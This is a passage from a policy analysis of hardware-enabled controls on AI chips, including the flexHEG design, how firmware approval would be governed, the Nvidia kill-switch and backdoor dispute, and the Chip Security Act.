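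Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Building this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. However, someone would have to check that the operator had not rewired the data centre, so the limit would offer little protection after a seizure.

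### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would combine several of these remedies. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the proposal for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), building on an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple.

The **guarantee processor** is a small open-source processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can check whether a rule is being followed without revealing the details. For example, it could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without disclosing the model. It could also block a run that exceeded the limit.

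The **secure enclosure** is a sealed case around both processors. A tamper-evident version shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive version has sensors that erase the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The tamper-responsive version is better if the hardware is seized, because it needs no message from outside. The sensors are separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody should be able to trigger the response remotely.

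How well the enclosure would hold against a government is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under an American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, and nobody is publicly known to have broken them. But Petrie and Aarne expect that states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. This is a serious weakness because a state is the most likely party to seize a whole data centre.

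The enclosure would also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open it after the factory seals it, and suggest including spare chips inside to cover failures. Keeping it sealed would rule out repairs by independent workshops like those that keep unsupported Nvidia chips running in China, including for honest owners of abandoned chips.

Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. If chip designers had to build the parts into new chips, they estimate those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work. As a rough guide, they consider an extra 1–2% on hardware costs acceptable in ordinary use, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support.

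Dalrymple's original version would have depended least on other people after the sale. Chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justify that much trust in untested hardware. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections and a register of owners, and a break could disrupt both.

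### Who may change flexHEG's rules

Aarne and Petrie propose requiring all members of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, to sign any new firmware. Each release would expire after a set time, such as three months, under the update-or-stop rule that CNAS proposed. A disagreement among the approvers could therefore stop every chip. To prevent that, a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current release.

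The number of signatures needed to extend existing rules involves another trade-off. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two could threaten to shut down the third's chips. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could also refuse to sign anything, to try to stop everyone else's chips. FlexHEG therefore reduces dependence on one vendor but makes the chips depend on relations between the approvers.

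The alternative is a verification-only agreement, in which chips report on their use but enforce nothing and need no forced updates. If the agreement collapses, they keep running. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to compare the options. Cooperation has a value of 1 and winning an AI race has a value of w. There is a chance c that racing ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win. Breaking it does not pay if:

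**w × (1 − c) × q < 1**

With w = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement is stable if q is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-only agreement would probably keep q lower, because the other state could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. Under enforced rules, that state's chips would still be locked while its rival pulled ahead. Failing open could therefore make an agreement between major powers more stable, even though it gives up control of seized chips. In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is probably unrealistic.

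### Defaults between stopping and running

A chip with FlexHEG could also keep working under restrictions after its firmware or licence expired. It would switch to a "baseline ruleset" that allowed only small clusters or workloads that authorities had already approved. This would let a company whose vendor had closed keep running an approved model, but would stop a thief from combining thousands of chips to train a new one.

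The fallback would reduce the damage from all three kinds of break, but it has to be right from the start. Nobody could force a hostile holder to install a fix, and authorities could not withdraw their approval if a model later proved dangerous. A baseline that allowed too much would provide little control, and one that allowed too little would be almost the same as stopping the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be too difficult for early versions.

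Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", in which an owner voluntarily puts a chip under certain rules for a fixed period and can't remove them early. When the period ends, the rules lapse unless the owner renews them. This is the reverse of an operating licence, because the chip becomes unrestricted if nobody acts. The design suits an honest owner after an abandonment, but someone who seized the chip would only have to wait for the rules to lapse.

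### The kill-switch and backdoor dispute

The political argument intensified in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's normal security. According to the translated notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

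Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. On 5 August, it published a longer argument, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post noted that medical scanners and air-traffic systems use Nvidia's GPUs, and warned that hackers could exploit a built-in control that the owner can't remove. Its main precedent was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption scheme that gave the government access and that researchers found to have fundamental flaws. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

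The same day, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to improve location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

In its statement, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers use knowingly and by choice. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it was optional, but it fits less well under Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for overseas cloud companies.

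Nvidia's security argument is strongest against a hidden command that one party controls. An openly documented licence with several signers would avoid both the secrecy and the control by one party. Nvidia's other objection, that owners should control their own chips, would still apply.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. SIA (2026) called the bill's proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, which weakens SIA's claim about feasibility, at least for tracking. But Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite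 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Supporters of on-chip features reply that openness, consent and a narrow scope can address these concerns. Under the flexHEG proposals, the design would be published and rival states could examine randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that a subtle weakness could still escape notice, and mention suspicions that American intelligence had weakened two encryption standards. One solution would be for two rival blocs to each make a guarantee processor, with the chip locking if the two processors' outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Openness can rule out a secret kill switch, but it doesn't make a declared one more acceptable to a buyer who fears sanctions.

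Consent is a stronger answer for features that only report. In a verification-only flexHEG system, users would know what they were disclosing and could refuse, although a government could punish them for refusing. The owner has much less choice if the chip needs a licence for all use.

The American proposals have already narrowed. In 2025, Foster planned to require rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act doesn't require such a kill switch, which makes the Act easier for buyers to accept but gives it little power over seized chips.

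Supporters also expect tracking to help sales. The Act's lead sponsors wrote to the Commerce Secretary in March 2026 that better protection against diversion would open new markets, according to Senator Cotton's office (2026). Six companies similarly told congressional leaders that they expected more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

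### Does fear of a cut-off drive buyers to other suppliers?

Sales of Nvidia chips in China are only weak evidence that buyers change suppliers because they fear a cut-off. In August 2025, soon after the summons, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Beijing was discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Suspicion of American chips can therefore coincide with official pressure against them, which makes it hard to tell what the companies would have chosen themselves. Beijing also had an interest in promoting Chinese chips.

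The more powerful H200 doesn't provide a clearer test. President Trump allowed its sale to China in December 2025, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none there by late February. Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary testified in April that none had been sent, and also pointed to a bureaucratic bottleneck on the American side. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had confirmed an order after months of uncertainty from Beijing. Delays by the two governments could therefore explain the lack of sales, and at least one customer still wanted the chips.

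China's black market in Nvidia servers suggests that many buyers will accept a high risk of losing support such as repairs, but they might still refuse a chip that would stop working within a week.

The evidence is stronger that customers look for alternatives after a cut-off, as Russian companies did when Western software suppliers left. Fouquet's argument about servicing chipmaking machines rests on the same pattern. But the behavior of customers who have already lost a supplier doesn't show how many others would leave because of a feature that might never be used against them.

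Nvidia's tracking requirement for overseas cloud companies may be a better test, because these companies can still buy its chips. If they began ordering fewer Nvidia chips than similar companies not covered by the requirement, that would support the industry's warning. The requirement is too recent for this comparison, and the comparison would measure the effect of tracking, not of a licence that can stop the chip.
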